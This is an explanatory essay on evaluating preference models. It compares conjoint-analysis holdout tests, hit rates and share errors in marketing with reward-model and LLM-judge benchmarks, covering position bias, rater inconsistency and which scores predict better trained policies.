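If a test shows each pair only once, the order of the replies can badly distort the score. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that one reward model scored 75.8 percent on a test in its original order and 29.6 percent with every pair reversed. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) first reported a test accuracy of about 95 percent, then found that the preferred reply had always come first. Accuracy was 64.7 percent with the effect of order removed.

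The usual remedy is to judge every pair in both orders and average the results. When a judge flips, it picks the right response once and the wrong one once, so the pair earns half credit. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders. It is right both times on 45, wrong both times on 15, and flips on 40:

average accuracy = (45 + 40 × ½) / 100 = 65%

Another judge that never flips its verdict and is right on 65 pairs gets the same score, although it is much more dependable. A judge that always picks the first response gets 50 percent regardless of what the responses contain.

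A stricter measure, which *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) calls consistent accuracy, counts a comparison as correct only if the judge is right in both orders. The first judge would then score 45 percent, the second 65 percent, and the judge that always picks the first response zero.

Half credit makes sense when two responses are about equally good. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) points out that the Bradley–Terry model then gives both outcomes nearly the same probability, so a flip is weak evidence about the judge's quality. Half credit is much harder to justify when one answer is correct and the other is wrong, as in JudgeBench. In either case, reporting the flip rate with the average helps, because the average alone can't distinguish a judge that is often undecided from one that is consistently mistaken.

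### What researchers report now

Accuracy was still the main measure in late 2026. *RM-OPD* (2026), from October, reports it on eight test suites. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), from November, still uses the first RewardBench, along with RM-Bench, but also counts correct verdicts that the judge reached for the wrong reasons. A judge trained on verdicts alone had 85.4 percent accuracy on RewardBench and a 21.6 percent rate of such verdicts. The paper's own method cut that rate to 5.1 percent but raised accuracy only to 86.1 percent, so accuracy alone would barely have distinguished the two judges.

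The best published score on RewardBench 2 rose from 77.2 in mid-2025 to at least 84.1 by June 2026, when *Skill-RM* (2026) listed that score for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. A version of the same model trained on 40 million pairs averages 96.0 on RM-Bench and scores 93.5 percent on the hard pairs, so RM-Bench may soon have the same problem as the first RewardBench.

Claims to have the best model need checking against results like these. Chen and colleagues say their judge surpasses all open-source reward models, based on its average score over two benchmarks. But they leave out Skywork's V2 models, one of which scores 92.8 on RM-Bench, compared with 76.1 for their judge. The proprietary judges they include date from 2024.

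Averages with the same name may also cover different questions. *Beyond Rubrics* drops the ties domain from RewardBench 2 and uses the other 1,763 prompts. *VERA* (2026) keeps it but has judges pick a single answer, so its score isn't comparable with the published ones. Papers also handle the order of responses differently. *VERA* averages over four arrangements, while *ConsistRM* (2026) requires the same verdict in both orders. Malik and colleagues prompt each judge in two ways, ranking the four responses together or rating them one at a time, and report whichever works better. This gives judges a small advantage over ordinary reward models, which get only one attempt.

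### How this differs from a marketing holdout

A conjoint holdout tests whether a model can predict the choices of particular people, usually people whose other answers helped build it. A random split of preference data can also put the same raters in both the training and held-out sets. This overlap helps a reward model less, because the model doesn't keep separate values for each rater, but it can still learn habits that the raters share. A benchmark changes the judges, the prompts and often the source of the responses at once. This is a harder test than asking new respondents about the same kinds of products, but a low score doesn't show which change caused it.

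The two fields also differ in how many answers they collect per question. Orme's rotating design collects 1,800 holdout answers on just 12 tasks, so an analyst can compare each product's predicted share with its observed share. RewardBench 2 has about as many answers, but only one per prompt. It therefore covers far more cases, and its overall score is accurate to within about two or three percentage points, although a score of 42 percent on the 160 prompts about precise instructions could be off by eight points. But a single answer per prompt gives no observed share to compare with a prediction. If a reward model implies that 60 percent of people would prefer a response, an analyst can't tell from RewardBench 2 whether the true figure is 60 percent or 90 percent.

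## How far can the held-out answers themselves be trusted?

Hit rate and pairwise accuracy count every mismatch between a prediction and a held-out answer as a model error, even though some mismatches come from problems with the answers. People sometimes give different answers when asked the same question twice, and what they pick in a survey may not be what they would buy.

### When people contradict themselves

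Suppose a respondent chooses between the same two credit cards many times and picks the Visa 90 percent of the time. The best a model can do is predict Visa every time, which gives a hit rate of 90 percent. If an analyst instead compares two of the person's answers, they match when both are Visa (0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of the time) or both are MasterCard (0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent). With any number of options,

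repeat agreement = p(1)² + p(2)² + … + p(n)²

best possible hit rate = the largest p

| Chance of picking the favorite of two options | Repeat agreement | Best possible hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 52% | 60% |
| 70% | 58% | 70% |
| 80% | 68% | 80% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Repeat agreement is usually lower than the best possible hit rate. Two answers to the same question can differ because either one is unusual, while a fixed prediction misses only when the one answer it is checked against is unusual.

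In a comment in the Sawtooth Software (2003) conference proceedings, the marketing scholar Dick Wittink notes that researchers increasingly judge predictions relative to the reliability of the holdout choices. That makes sense, but an analyst can easily mistake repeat agreement for the highest hit rate a model could reach, which makes the model look closer to perfect than it is. In the Visa example, a model with a hit rate of 82 percent would seem to have no room for improvement, when it could still gain eight percentage points.

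Some respondents answer the same question differently when it is repeated. In a Dutch survey, *Keep it green, simple and socially fair*, Georgarakis, Bauwens and colleagues (2021) asked 74 people who generate their own electricity how they would like to trade the surplus. Each of the 12 tasks offered three arrangements that differed in features such as carbon emissions, price and monthly effort. The third and twelfth tasks were identical, and 81.1 percent of respondents (60 of the 74) gave the same answer to both. The model's hit rate on the holdouts was 70.3 percent.

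The best possible score can't be determined from the 81.1 percent agreement rate alone, so dividing the model's score by that rate doesn't establish that the model achieved 87 percent of what was possible. If all the respondents were equally consistent, each would have to pick their favorite of the three arrangements about 90 percent of the time to produce that much agreement, and the best possible score would also be about 90 percent. If 72 percent of them always repeated their choice and the rest clicked at random, agreement would be the same but the best possible score would be only 81 percent. These two cases put the model between 11 and 20 points short of the best possible score, but the uncertainty is greater than that because, with 74 people, the agreement rate itself has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 72 to 90 percent.

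The formula also assumes that the second answer doesn't depend on the first. Someone who remembers the earlier answer and repeats it to seem consistent raises the agreement rate, possibly above the true ceiling. Someone who pays more attention to price as the survey goes on, as Orme says people do, lowers the rate. The Dutch researchers put eight other tasks between the two copies, which makes memory less of a problem but gives people more time to change how they answer.

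### When people disagree with each other

The same arithmetic applies when readers are consistent but disagree with one another. Suppose 70 percent of readers always prefer the goldfish couplets to the looser poem, and the rest always prefer the looser poem. Because a standard reward model ranks the same poem first for everyone, its accuracy on this pair can't exceed 70 percent. Two readers chosen at random would agree 58 percent of the time.

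The best possible accuracy on a test set is the average size of the majority across its pairs. If half the pairs split people 70 to 30 and the other half 95 to 5, that is 82.5 percent. GPT-4o's 67.7 percent on human votes could be close to the best possible or quite poor, depending on how divided people were about those pairs. Collecting several votes on each pair would show which.

Extra votes also change the score if the benchmark uses the majority's choice as the right answer. When 70 percent of people prefer the couplets, a single voter picks them 70 percent of the time, a majority of three voters 78 percent and a majority of five 84 percent. A model that always picks the couplets would gain 14 points if the benchmark's makers collected five votes per pair instead of one, even though 30 percent of readers would still disagree with its choice.

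A conjoint model with separate part-worths for each person doesn't have this limit. It can predict the couplets for some people and the looser poem for others, and be right about all of them. *Conjoint Analysis in Marketing*, a 1990 review by Green and Srinivasan, reports that models fitted to individuals predict significantly better than models fitted to the whole sample or to segments of it. Green and Srinivasan say analysts usually work at the individual level because people's preferences differ so much. The advantage mostly disappears for people whose part-worths are unknown.

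### Ratings without a settled preference

All of this assumes that people have preferences, even if they express them unreliably. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many of the ratings used to train language models don't reflect a genuine preference. They draw on decades of survey research. In 1964, Philip Converse found that when people were asked the same political questions at different times, their earlier answers to several questions were only weakly related to their later ones. Many respondents apparently had no opinion and answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

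In other cases, people form a preference on the spot, and it depends on how the question is worded. They choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" than when it is described as having a "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing. A rater who has never thought about whether a chatbot's answer on immigration is neutral may also be swayed by how the question is worded.

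Raters can also interpret the instructions differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. Each could answer a repeated question the same way every time, so high repeat agreement wouldn't show that they are judging what the developer wanted.

Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data on how people judge AI. This reversed the majority's verdict about harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They also found that the inconsistent ratings were biased in particular directions, so collecting more of them wouldn't cancel out the errors. A held-out split from the same raters would have the same bias.

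The 18.6 percent figure doesn't show that the remaining raters were right, because removing any sizable group would reverse some close verdicts. Harmfulness is also one of the harder things to judge, and the paper accepts that people probably have stable preferences when one of two responses is clearly better. It also accepts that a rater who picks one response in 75 percent of contexts may have a real but weak preference worth training on. The argument is therefore much stronger for ratings of political neutrality or emotional support than for a choice between a working bug fix and a broken one.

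The paper's proposed checks include repeating questions in later sessions, rewording them and randomizing their order. Marketers already repeat holdout tasks within a single survey.

### Choices with money at stake

A respondent can have a settled preference and still answer carelessly, because the answer has no consequences. In most conjoint surveys, both the ordinary tasks and the holdouts are hypothetical. If people overstate what they would pay in both, the model will learn the exaggeration and still predict the holdouts well. To find the error, researchers need to compare the predictions with choices in which people spend their own money.

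*Incentive-aligned conjoint analysis* (Ding, Grewal and Liechty, 2005) compared hypothetical answers with answers that had real consequences, in a Chinese restaurant at dinnertime. One group answered an ordinary conjoint survey about dinner specials. For the other group, the researchers would pick one of the survey's tasks at random and treat the person's answer as a real order, which gave people a reason to take every task seriously. The model from the hypothetical survey correctly predicted 26 percent of choices from a menu of 20 specials and the option to buy nothing, compared with 48 percent for the model from the survey with real consequences.

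This method requires the researchers to be able to supply almost any product in the survey, which is easy for a restaurant but not for an electronics company. *An Incentive-Aligned Mechanism for Conjoint Analysis* (Ding, 2007) describes a method that needs only one real version of the product. The researcher uses a person's survey answers to estimate what that version is worth to them, then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than the estimate, the person buys the product at that price. Someone who exaggerates in the survey may have to pay more than the product is worth to them, and someone who understates its value may miss a bargain, so answering honestly is the best strategy.

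*Crossing incentive alignment and adaptive designs in choice-based conjoint* (Sablotny-Wackershauser, Lichters and colleagues, 2024) collects 18 such comparisons from earlier work and adds new ones. The table shows a selection, with the new results in the last three rows.

| Product | Options in the holdout | People per group | Hit rate, hypothetical survey | Hit rate, real consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
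| Chinese dinner | 20 + none | 27 | 26% | 48% |
| iPod nano | 16 + none | 59 | 17% | 36% |
| Movie streaming | 3 | 39 | 82% | 90% |
| Music streaming | 3 + none | 478 | 49% | 59% |
| Smartwatch | 12 + none | 263 | 24% | 33% |
| Food processor | 10 | 106 | 19% | 26% |
| Food processor | 6 | 106 | 26% | 34% |
| Food processor, free to buy nothing | 6 | 106 | 23% | 37% |

Real consequences raised the hit rate in 17 of the 18 earlier comparisons. The exception was another test of movie streaming, where the hypothetical model was already right 90 percent of the time. But the largest gains come from small samples. In the restaurant comparison, the difference between 26 and 48 percent is about six people, or 1.7 standard errors. In the comparisons with at least 100 people per group, the gain was between 7 and 15 percentage points, which is probably a better guide to what a company could expect.

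Asking people about products closer to what they want helped about as much as adding real consequences. Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues also tested an adaptive survey, in which people first design their ideal product and then choose among products similar to it. In the three food-processor tests, the hypothetical version of this survey had hit rates of 38, 39 and 35 percent, against 26, 34 and 37 percent for the ordinary survey with real consequences. Adding real consequences to the adaptive survey gave 41, 50 and 46 percent. So a low hit rate in a hypothetical survey may mean that people were asked about products they would never consider, rather than that they answered dishonestly or carelessly.

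The researchers also found that real consequences made people think longer but didn't necessarily make their preferences more consistent. An analyst who looked only at repeat agreement could therefore miss the improvement.

### Descriptions and physical products

Incentives can't help people report a preference about something they haven't properly seen. In *Accounting for Discrepancies between Online and Offline Product Evaluations*, Dzyabura, Jagabathula and Muller (2018) asked 122 people to rate descriptions of 20 messenger bags on a computer and then rate the actual bags in person. Everyone entered a raffle for cash and a bag matched to their stated preferences, so they had a reason to answer truthfully both times.

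| Feature | Part-worth online | Part-worth with real bags |
|---|---|---|
| Large size instead of small | +0.27 | −0.31 |
| Strap pad | +0.51 | +0.25 |
| Water bottle pocket | +0.45 | +0.17 |
| Laptop compartment instead of no dividers | +0.62 | +0.88 |
| Each extra dollar of price | −0.011 | −0.0075 |

In the online survey, the average participant valued the large bag at about $25 more than the small one, but with the bags in front of them, they valued it at about $41 less. A holdout task in that survey would not have revealed the reversal, because people would have kept preferring the large bag as long as they only read about it.

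Another 40 people rated the real bags first and the online descriptions second. They preferred the small bag both times, so the reversal in the main group seems to come from people learning how big the large bag was. But they still gave the water bottle pocket a part-worth of 0.33 online, after giving it almost exactly zero in person. A pocket gets its own line in a list of features but is easy to overlook on a real bag. Better descriptions might therefore fix the error about size but not the one about the pocket.

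The researchers then tested whether online answers could predict choices among real bags. A new group of 67 people made 20 choices online and five in person, each among four bags. The model based on the online answers had an average log-likelihood of −1.64 on the in-person choices, which is worse than the −1.39 it would have scored by giving every bag a 25 percent chance. A few overconfident predictions may explain the low score.

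To correct the online data, the researchers found, for each new person, the 30 people in the original study with the most similar online part-worths and averaged those people's in-person part-worths. This raised the log-likelihood to −1.19. The method could save a company a lot of money, since in-person participants cost $100 to $150 each and online ones $2 to $3. It also changed which four bags the model chose to maximize revenue, from three large ones with the online data alone to one after the correction.

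### Predictions compared with store sales

Sales records seem like the most convincing test, since they show what shoppers bought. Greg Rogers of Procter & Gamble and Tim Renken, also in the Sawtooth Software proceedings, compared how strongly people responded to price in conjoint surveys and in statistical models of store sales. The surveys covered washing powder, salted snacks, facial tissue and potato crisps. Each had between 567 and 650 respondents, and the comparison included 18 products or product lines in total.

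The surveys overstated the response to a 10 percent price increase by 12 percent on average, and the response to a 10 percent price cut by 51 percent. For price cuts, the predicted change in sales was off by an average of 12.4 percentage points. Halving all the utilities reduced this error to 7.2 points.

This error is the opposite of the usual worry about hypothetical surveys, that people care too little about price because they aren't spending real money. The messenger bag results also go against that worry, since participants gave price more weight online than in person. A survey displays every product's price prominently, while a shopper may not notice that a familiar brand of tissues has become 10 percent cheaper. Hypothetical answers can therefore overstate or understate people's willingness to pay, depending on how the survey differs from the shop.

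Store sales are also an imperfect standard. The sales data in this study came from several months before the surveys and covered about 80 percent of the market. Wittink adds that US store data at the time left out Walmart, and that most price changes in such data are temporary promotions. People may respond differently to a one-week discount than to a permanent price cut, so the survey and the sales model may not have measured the same thing.

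In the same volume, Bjorn Arenoe of the Dutch research company SKIM compared ten of its conjoint studies with actual market shares. Two earlier papers had covered only four studies between them. Arenoe's studies covered shampoo, detergent and similar products, with 12 to 30 products in each market. He analyzed each study in 28 ways, and the median share error ranged from 2.1 percentage points in the best study to 6.3 in the worst, which covered 21 dishwashing detergents. Products in that market had an average share of less than five percent, which was smaller than the median error.

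Much of the error came from sources other than people's answers. The survey showed respondents every product, but many shops stocked only some of them. When Arenoe weighted each predicted share by how widely stores carried the product, the share error fell by 1.1 points on average and by 6.1 points in one study. An analyst who skipped this step could easily have attributed that error to respondents' answers. Using hierarchical Bayes to estimate separate part-worths for each respondent, rather than a single set for everyone, made no consistent difference. It significantly reduced the share error in two studies and increased it in three.

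In a master's thesis, *Identifying variables impacting external validity of conjoint analysis*, Schipper (2021) looked for patterns across a larger collection of consumer-goods studies. Predictions were closer to market shares when a study had more respondents and when people bought the product often. They were further off when more products competed in the market.

These comparisons mostly test whether a model can reproduce a market that already exists. Managers usually want to know what will happen if they change a product or its price, and Wittink says there is very little evidence about that. Arenoe repeats the suggestion that such tests are scarce in general because companies have no real incentive to publish them. If so, the published results may also be better than average.

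### What would count as a purchase for a reward model?

The judgments of people paid to compare AI responses resemble the online ratings of the messenger bags more than purchases. Someone who buys a bag gives up money for it and, in a shop, can inspect it first. A person comparing AI responses usually does neither. They don't have to send the email to the landlord, and they may read two bug fixes without running either one.

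Developers could get closer by adapting the restaurant experiment. They could ask people to bring their own tasks, show them two responses to each, and have them use the response they preferred for one task chosen at random. A rater who really had to write to a landlord would probably care less about elegant phrasing and more about whether the letter would get the heating fixed.

They could also look at what users do. Ghafouri and colleagues list the ability to predict actual choices as one sign that a stated preference is genuine. A programmer who keeps a suggested fix has shown more commitment to it than a rater who clicked on it. Subscriptions involve real money, but each one covers so many responses that a renewal is almost no evidence of which response the user prefers in any particular pair.

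Even behavior of this kind can mislead. The programmer may keep a fix because its bug hasn't caused trouble yet, and someone who follows bad tax advice may not learn it was wrong until much later. A purchase has the same weakness, since it shows what the buyer expected, not whether they were satisfied. Checking whether the answer is correct is therefore a better test for code and taxes than watching what people choose. A poem about a goldfish has no correct answer, so the nearest thing to a purchase is probably the choice of someone who wanted the poem and will use it.

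## Why can a model predict market shares well and individual choices badly?

A manufacturer planning next year's production needs to know how many machines it will sell, and which customers buy them matters little. *Forecasting*, Bierlaire's lecture slides on choice models, calls prediction about a single individual "of little use in practice". Marketers with this kind of question score a model by its share error, the average gap in percentage points between predicted and observed shares. If a model predicts shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent and people's choices split 44, 33 and 23, the share error is (6 + 3 + 3) / 3 = 4 points.

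### Errors that cancel

Suppose 100 buyers choose between products A and B, and 60 of them choose A. The table shows three models that make different mistakes.

| Mistakes | Hit rate | Predicted share of A | Share error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigns 20 A-buyers to B and 20 B-buyers to A | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Assigns 15 B-buyers to A | 85% | 75% | 15 points |
| Assigns everyone to A | 60% | 100% | 40 points |

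The model with no share error is wrong about 40 people, but its mistakes in one direction offset those in the other. The model with the best hit rate makes far fewer mistakes, all of which favor A. With two products,

miss rate = (buyers wrongly assigned to A + buyers wrongly assigned to B) / all buyers

share error = |buyers wrongly assigned to A − buyers wrongly assigned to B| / all buyers

When each buyer counts as one predicted purchase, the share error can't be larger than the miss rate. If the hit rate is 95 percent, the share error is at most five points, but if the hit rate is 60 percent, it can be anywhere from zero to 40 points.

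The share error also depends on the number of products. Fifteen misplaced buyers out of 100 can produce a share error of 15 points with two products but at most three points with ten, because the same mistakes are averaged over more shares. A share error of three points could therefore be good for a market with two products but poor for one with 20.

Some errors in predicting individual choices come from randomness in the choices themselves, not from the model, and these errors mostly cancel out in the total. If 1,000 people each have a 60 percent chance of choosing A, the best possible hit rate is about 60 percent, but A's share will fall within about three percentage points of 60 percent 19 times out of 20.

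Cancellation can also hide serious errors within groups of buyers. Suppose half of the 100 buyers are commercial builders and half are residential ones, and the model that misplaces 40 people wrongly assigns 20 commercial builders to A and 20 residential builders to B. A's overall share is right, but its share is 40 points too high among commercial builders and 40 points too low among residential ones. A company that used the model to assign its salespeople would send them to the wrong customers. Orme's construction-equipment study reported separate shares for these two groups, and testing only the overall share would not have validated them.

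### Two ways to compute a share

A choice simulator can turn utilities into shares in two main ways. Under the first-choice rule, it assigns each person to the product with the highest utility and counts the results. Sawtooth Software gives an example with 500 people choosing between a vanilla cone for $0.80 and a strawberry cone for $1.00. If the vanilla cone has the higher utility for 300 of them, its predicted share is 60 percent.

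The other method, which Sawtooth calls share of preference, averages people's logit probabilities. The two methods can give different answers about which product will sell best. Suppose 60 people slightly prefer a Visa to a MasterCard, each with a 62 percent chance of choosing the Visa, and 40 strongly prefer the MasterCard, each with a 10 percent chance of choosing the Visa.

first choice: Visa's share = 60 / 100 = 60%

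averaged probabilities: Visa's share = 0.60 × 62% + 0.40 × 10% = 41%

The first-choice rule treats a slight preference as a certain purchase. The 41 percent forecast is better if the probabilities are right, but 60 percent is right if people who slightly prefer the Visa buy it every time. Sawtooth Software's *Market Simulator Models* points out that multiplying all the part-worths by the same positive number leaves first-choice shares unchanged, whereas averaged probabilities depend on the scale of the utilities.

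First-choice shares are also less stable, because a tiny change in someone's estimated utilities can move their whole purchase from one product to another. Sawtooth Software's *Market Simulation Methods* recommends the first-choice rule only for large samples, and only when holdout choices or, preferably, actual market choices show that it predicts shares better than the alternatives.

A share error depends on the simulator's rule as well as the part-worths, whereas a hit rate depends only on each person's top-ranked product. *The Effectiveness of Alternative Preference Elicitation Procedures in Predicting Choice* (Huber, Wittink, Fiedler and Miller, 1993) reported both scores for a large national study and described the share error from a logit simulator as a new measure. The researchers wanted to know which kinds of survey question predict choices best, and found that models combining several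 kinds consistently did better than models that relied on one.

Adaptive conjoint analysis combines direct ratings of features with comparisons between pairs of products. It predicted choices better than ratings of complete product descriptions when respondents had no warm-up questions, but the difference disappeared once the researchers added the direct feature ratings to the data from the complete descriptions. The most accurate method combined feature ratings, paired comparisons and ratings of complete descriptions. Ratings of complete descriptions also predicted choices better when people gave them after the other tasks, so some of the benefit of a longer survey may come from practice.

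### When individual differences hardly matter

A model can sometimes predict shares well even if it gets people's part-worths quite wrong. Krieger, Green and Umesh (1998), in *Effect of Level of Disaggregation on Conjoint Cross Validations*, argue that this is likely when everyone agrees which levels of a feature are better. Nearly everyone prefers a lower rent and a safer neighborhood, even if they disagree about how much each matters. They would choose an apartment that is better on both, regardless of the weights.

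Suppose one renter gives low rent twice as much weight as a short commute, and another does the reverse. With the two features measured on comparable scales, the correlation between the renters' utilities depends on which apartments are available:

| Apartments on offer | Correlation between rent advantage and commute advantage | Correlation between the two renters' utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap ones tend to be close | 0.5 | 0.93 |
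| Rent and commute are unrelated | 0 | 0.80 |
| Cheap ones tend to be far away | −0.5 | 0.50 |

An analyst could mix up the two renters' part-worths and still rank most apartments in the top row correctly for both, but the mistake would matter much more in the bottom row. Real markets often resemble the bottom row, because better products usually cost more. Conjoint surveys usually vary features more or less independently, so errors in the weights can look less important in a holdout task than they would be in a shop.

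Krieger and his co-authors cite a simulation in which part-worths derived only from the order of each feature's levels and the order of the features' importance had an average correlation of 0.73 with the true part-worths. They also describe two earlier comparisons, on student apartments and roadside insurance, in which models that pooled everyone's answers predicted shares about as well as models with separate part-worths for each person. Respondents largely agreed about which levels were better, even for the brand of insurance.

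People disagree much more about a feature such as color. Suppose half of all buyers will only drive a red car and half will only drive a blue one. A pooled model finds no average preference for either color, so it correctly predicts a 50–50 split between one red car and one blue car. But if a second, identical blue car enters the market, the model predicts that each car will get a third of sales. In fact, the red car would keep its 50 percent, and the two blue cars would split the rest. The average share error rises from zero to 11 points, and the company selling the red car would wrongly expect to lose sales.

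Krieger and colleagues tested six models on 128 business students who evaluated sporty cars that varied in make, color, price, gas mileage, sound system and warranty. For the holdouts, students divided 100 points among four cars at a time according to how likely they were to choose each one. Models fitted to individuals predicted these answers best. One method that sorted students into four groups by taste was off by 14.8 points on average, and another that found only two groups was off by 20.5. A single model for everyone did even worse.

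The paper presents these numbers as errors in predicting market shares, but it describes comparing probabilities across individuals as well as sets of cars, so they seem to be average errors in predicting each student's choices, before errors for different students offset each other. The average share in a set of four cars is only 25 percent, so an error of 20 points in the market total would be very large. The study is good evidence that pooled models miss individual differences in taste, but weaker evidence that they get total shares wrong. In Arenoe's comparison with actual consumer-goods markets, individual part-worths had no consistent advantage in predicting shares, which also suggests that the harm from pooling depends on the market.

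### Ranking AI systems by their win rates

Someone choosing between two chatbots for a company has a question much like the factory's. They want to know which one users would prefer more often, and can tolerate mistakes about individual replies. A reward model or an AI judge can compare the chatbots' replies to many prompts, and a chatbot's predicted win rate is the fraction of comparisons it wins.

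Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, using 16,038 votes from 6,120 people on replies from 20 language models. The votes, part of the Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) benchmark, come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, read replies from two anonymous models and pick the better one. An ensemble of AI judges matched only 68.6 percent of the individual votes, but its ranking of the 20 models had a correlation of 0.965 with the human ranking, where 1 would mean an identical order.

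Random mistakes shrink the gaps between systems without reversing them. Suppose people prefer system A to system B in 70 percent of comparisons, and a judge matches the vote 70 percent of the time regardless of which system won:

predicted win rate of A = 0.70 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 58%

The judge greatly understates A's lead but still puts A first. Each system in PPE appears in about 1,600 comparisons, which is enough to detect fairly small leads. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows more generally that if a judge behaves the same way toward every system, scores with two levels, such as right and wrong, are enough to identify the true ranking. With three or more levels, consistent behavior no longer guarantees this.

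Judges don't always treat systems alike. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges evaluate 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine systems, with each pair of replies shown in both orders. They measured agreement with individual votes using Cohen's kappa, which is zero when agreement is no better than chance and one when it is perfect. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, the fraction of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the fraction they put in opposite orders. The number of reversed pairs in the table can be calculated from tau.

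| Judge | Kappa with votes | Tau with human ranking | Reversed system pairs, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

Before the study, Han and Kim predicted that the median tau would be above 0.8, but it was 0.67. GPT-6 Luna favored Anthropic's systems much more than human voters did, and having the judge read more replies doesn't cancel a bias like that. For 23 system pairs where people had a clear preference, Han and Kim drew repeated samples of up to 100 verdicts to test whether each judge reliably picked the same winner as people. Luna failed on 16 pairs, while Haiku and Flash-Lite each failed on one. On the other 22, Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts, sometimes fewer than the number of human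 votes required.

Checking results against another company's model helped only in some cases. Haiku and Flash-Lite produced the same conclusion on all 23 pairs, including one shared error. By itself, Luna produced statistically significant conclusions on 14 pairs, and seven were correct. Keeping only those that matched Haiku's removed most of Luna's errors but left just eight conclusions, seven of them correct.

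With only nine systems, the ranking correlations are rough, and random mistakes alone could have produced any of the five correlations. The evidence of bias comes from how the judges treated particular companies' systems. The results show only that Haiku's preferences are closer than the larger Opus's to those of Chatbot Arena voters, not that Haiku is a better judge.

### Which score predicts a better-trained model?

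When a developer trains a policy, the reward model has to distinguish between several responses that the same policy wrote to the same prompt, so knowing which company's chatbot is usually better doesn't help. Frick and colleagues tested which scores predict success in training.

The researchers took nine popular reward models with high scores on the first RewardBench and used each to train a copy of the same language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training set had 8,000 prompts, 7,000 from Chatbot Arena and 1,000 from tests of math and general knowledge. The base model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, with varying amounts of randomness, and each reward model scored all 16. Each reward model's highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and the researchers took the rejected one from a random position in that model's ranking, using the same positions for every reward model. They then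 trained each copy by direct preference optimization (DPO) on the 8,000 pairs from its reward model.

The copies differed only in which reward model had labeled their data. For six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users compared the copies' replies with each other and with those of three untrained models, without knowing which model wrote each one. The researchers used the 12,190 votes to give each model an Arena score. The table compares those scores with three measures of the reward models. Same-model accuracy is the average fraction of pairs in which the reward model preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one by the same language model.

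| Reward model | Accuracy on human votes | Same-model accuracy | Correlation with human ranking of 20 systems | Arena score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 62% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 60% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 64% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 61% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4% | 61% | 0.88 | 1176 |
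| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6% | 56% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 63% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-340B | 59.3% | 61% | 0.86 | 1172 |

The base model scored 1178 without this training, so four of the nine reward models produced no improvement. The best trained copy scored 44 points above the worst, which means users would prefer it to the worst about 56 percent of the time.

Skywork-Gemma-27B ranked the 20 systems better than the other eight reward models did, but the copy of the base model trained on its choices was no better than the original. Skywork-Gemma-27B also had the lowest accuracy on both kinds of pairs. It may have recognized general qualities of the stronger systems' writing, which would help it rank systems but not choose among 16 responses that all came from Llama.

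Across the nine models, accuracy on human votes correlates at about 0.71 with the final Arena scores, and system ranking at about −0.05. Frick and colleagues tried many combinations of measures and prompt types, and report a correlation of 0.77 for their evaluations overall. They think accuracy predicts training results better because it tests individual preferences, while a system ranking averages over them.

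A reward model's accuracy on its weaker categories predicted the outcome better than its average accuracy did. When the researchers gave more weight to the kinds of prompt on which each reward model was least accurate, the correlation rose to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area in which the reward model is inaccurate, so high accuracy elsewhere doesn't make up for it. In a share forecast, however, overrating a product among one group of buyers can offset underrating it among another.

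Scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the final results. This suggests that a developer choosing among the leading reward models in 2024 could not rely on the benchmark to find the best one for training. It doesn't show that the benchmark failed to separate good reward models from bad ones, because the researchers had chosen models that already did well on it.

Nine models are too few to establish how well any of these scores works. A correlation of 0.77 among nine models has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and when many measures are tried, the best one probably looks better than it is. Removing the two Athene models also lowers the correlation between accuracy on human votes and the final scores from 0.71 to about 0.28.

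The test votes and the final votes also came from the same website, which probably helped accuracy on human votes predict the outcome. When the researchers adjusted the final scores for style, their correlations with measures based on human votes fell slightly, but those with measures of correctness didn't change.

The experiment covers only one base model and one training method. A policy trained with PPO, unlike one trained with DPO, keeps generating new responses during training and can find ones that the reward model badly overrates. Frick and colleagues caution that PPO might therefore require different qualities in a reward model, and PPE includes best-of-n performance curves partly for that reason.

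### Matching the test to the use

For a demand forecast, share error is a more useful score than hit rate, provided the analyst checks it on several sets of products and separately for any group of buyers that matters to the decision. An online shop that recommends one product to each visitor needs a good hit rate, because a bad recommendation to one customer doesn't cancel out the opposite mistake with another. For someone choosing between finished chatbots, the nearest equivalent to share error is a ranking of the systems.

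Training a policy is closer to the shop's problem. If the reward model scores a wrong tax answer too high on one prompt and a right one too low on another, both errors train the policy to give worse answers. The most relevant test is therefore how accurately the reward model ranks several responses to the same prompt, preferably responses written by the policy the developer plans to train.

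## What do these scores miss about the size of preferences?

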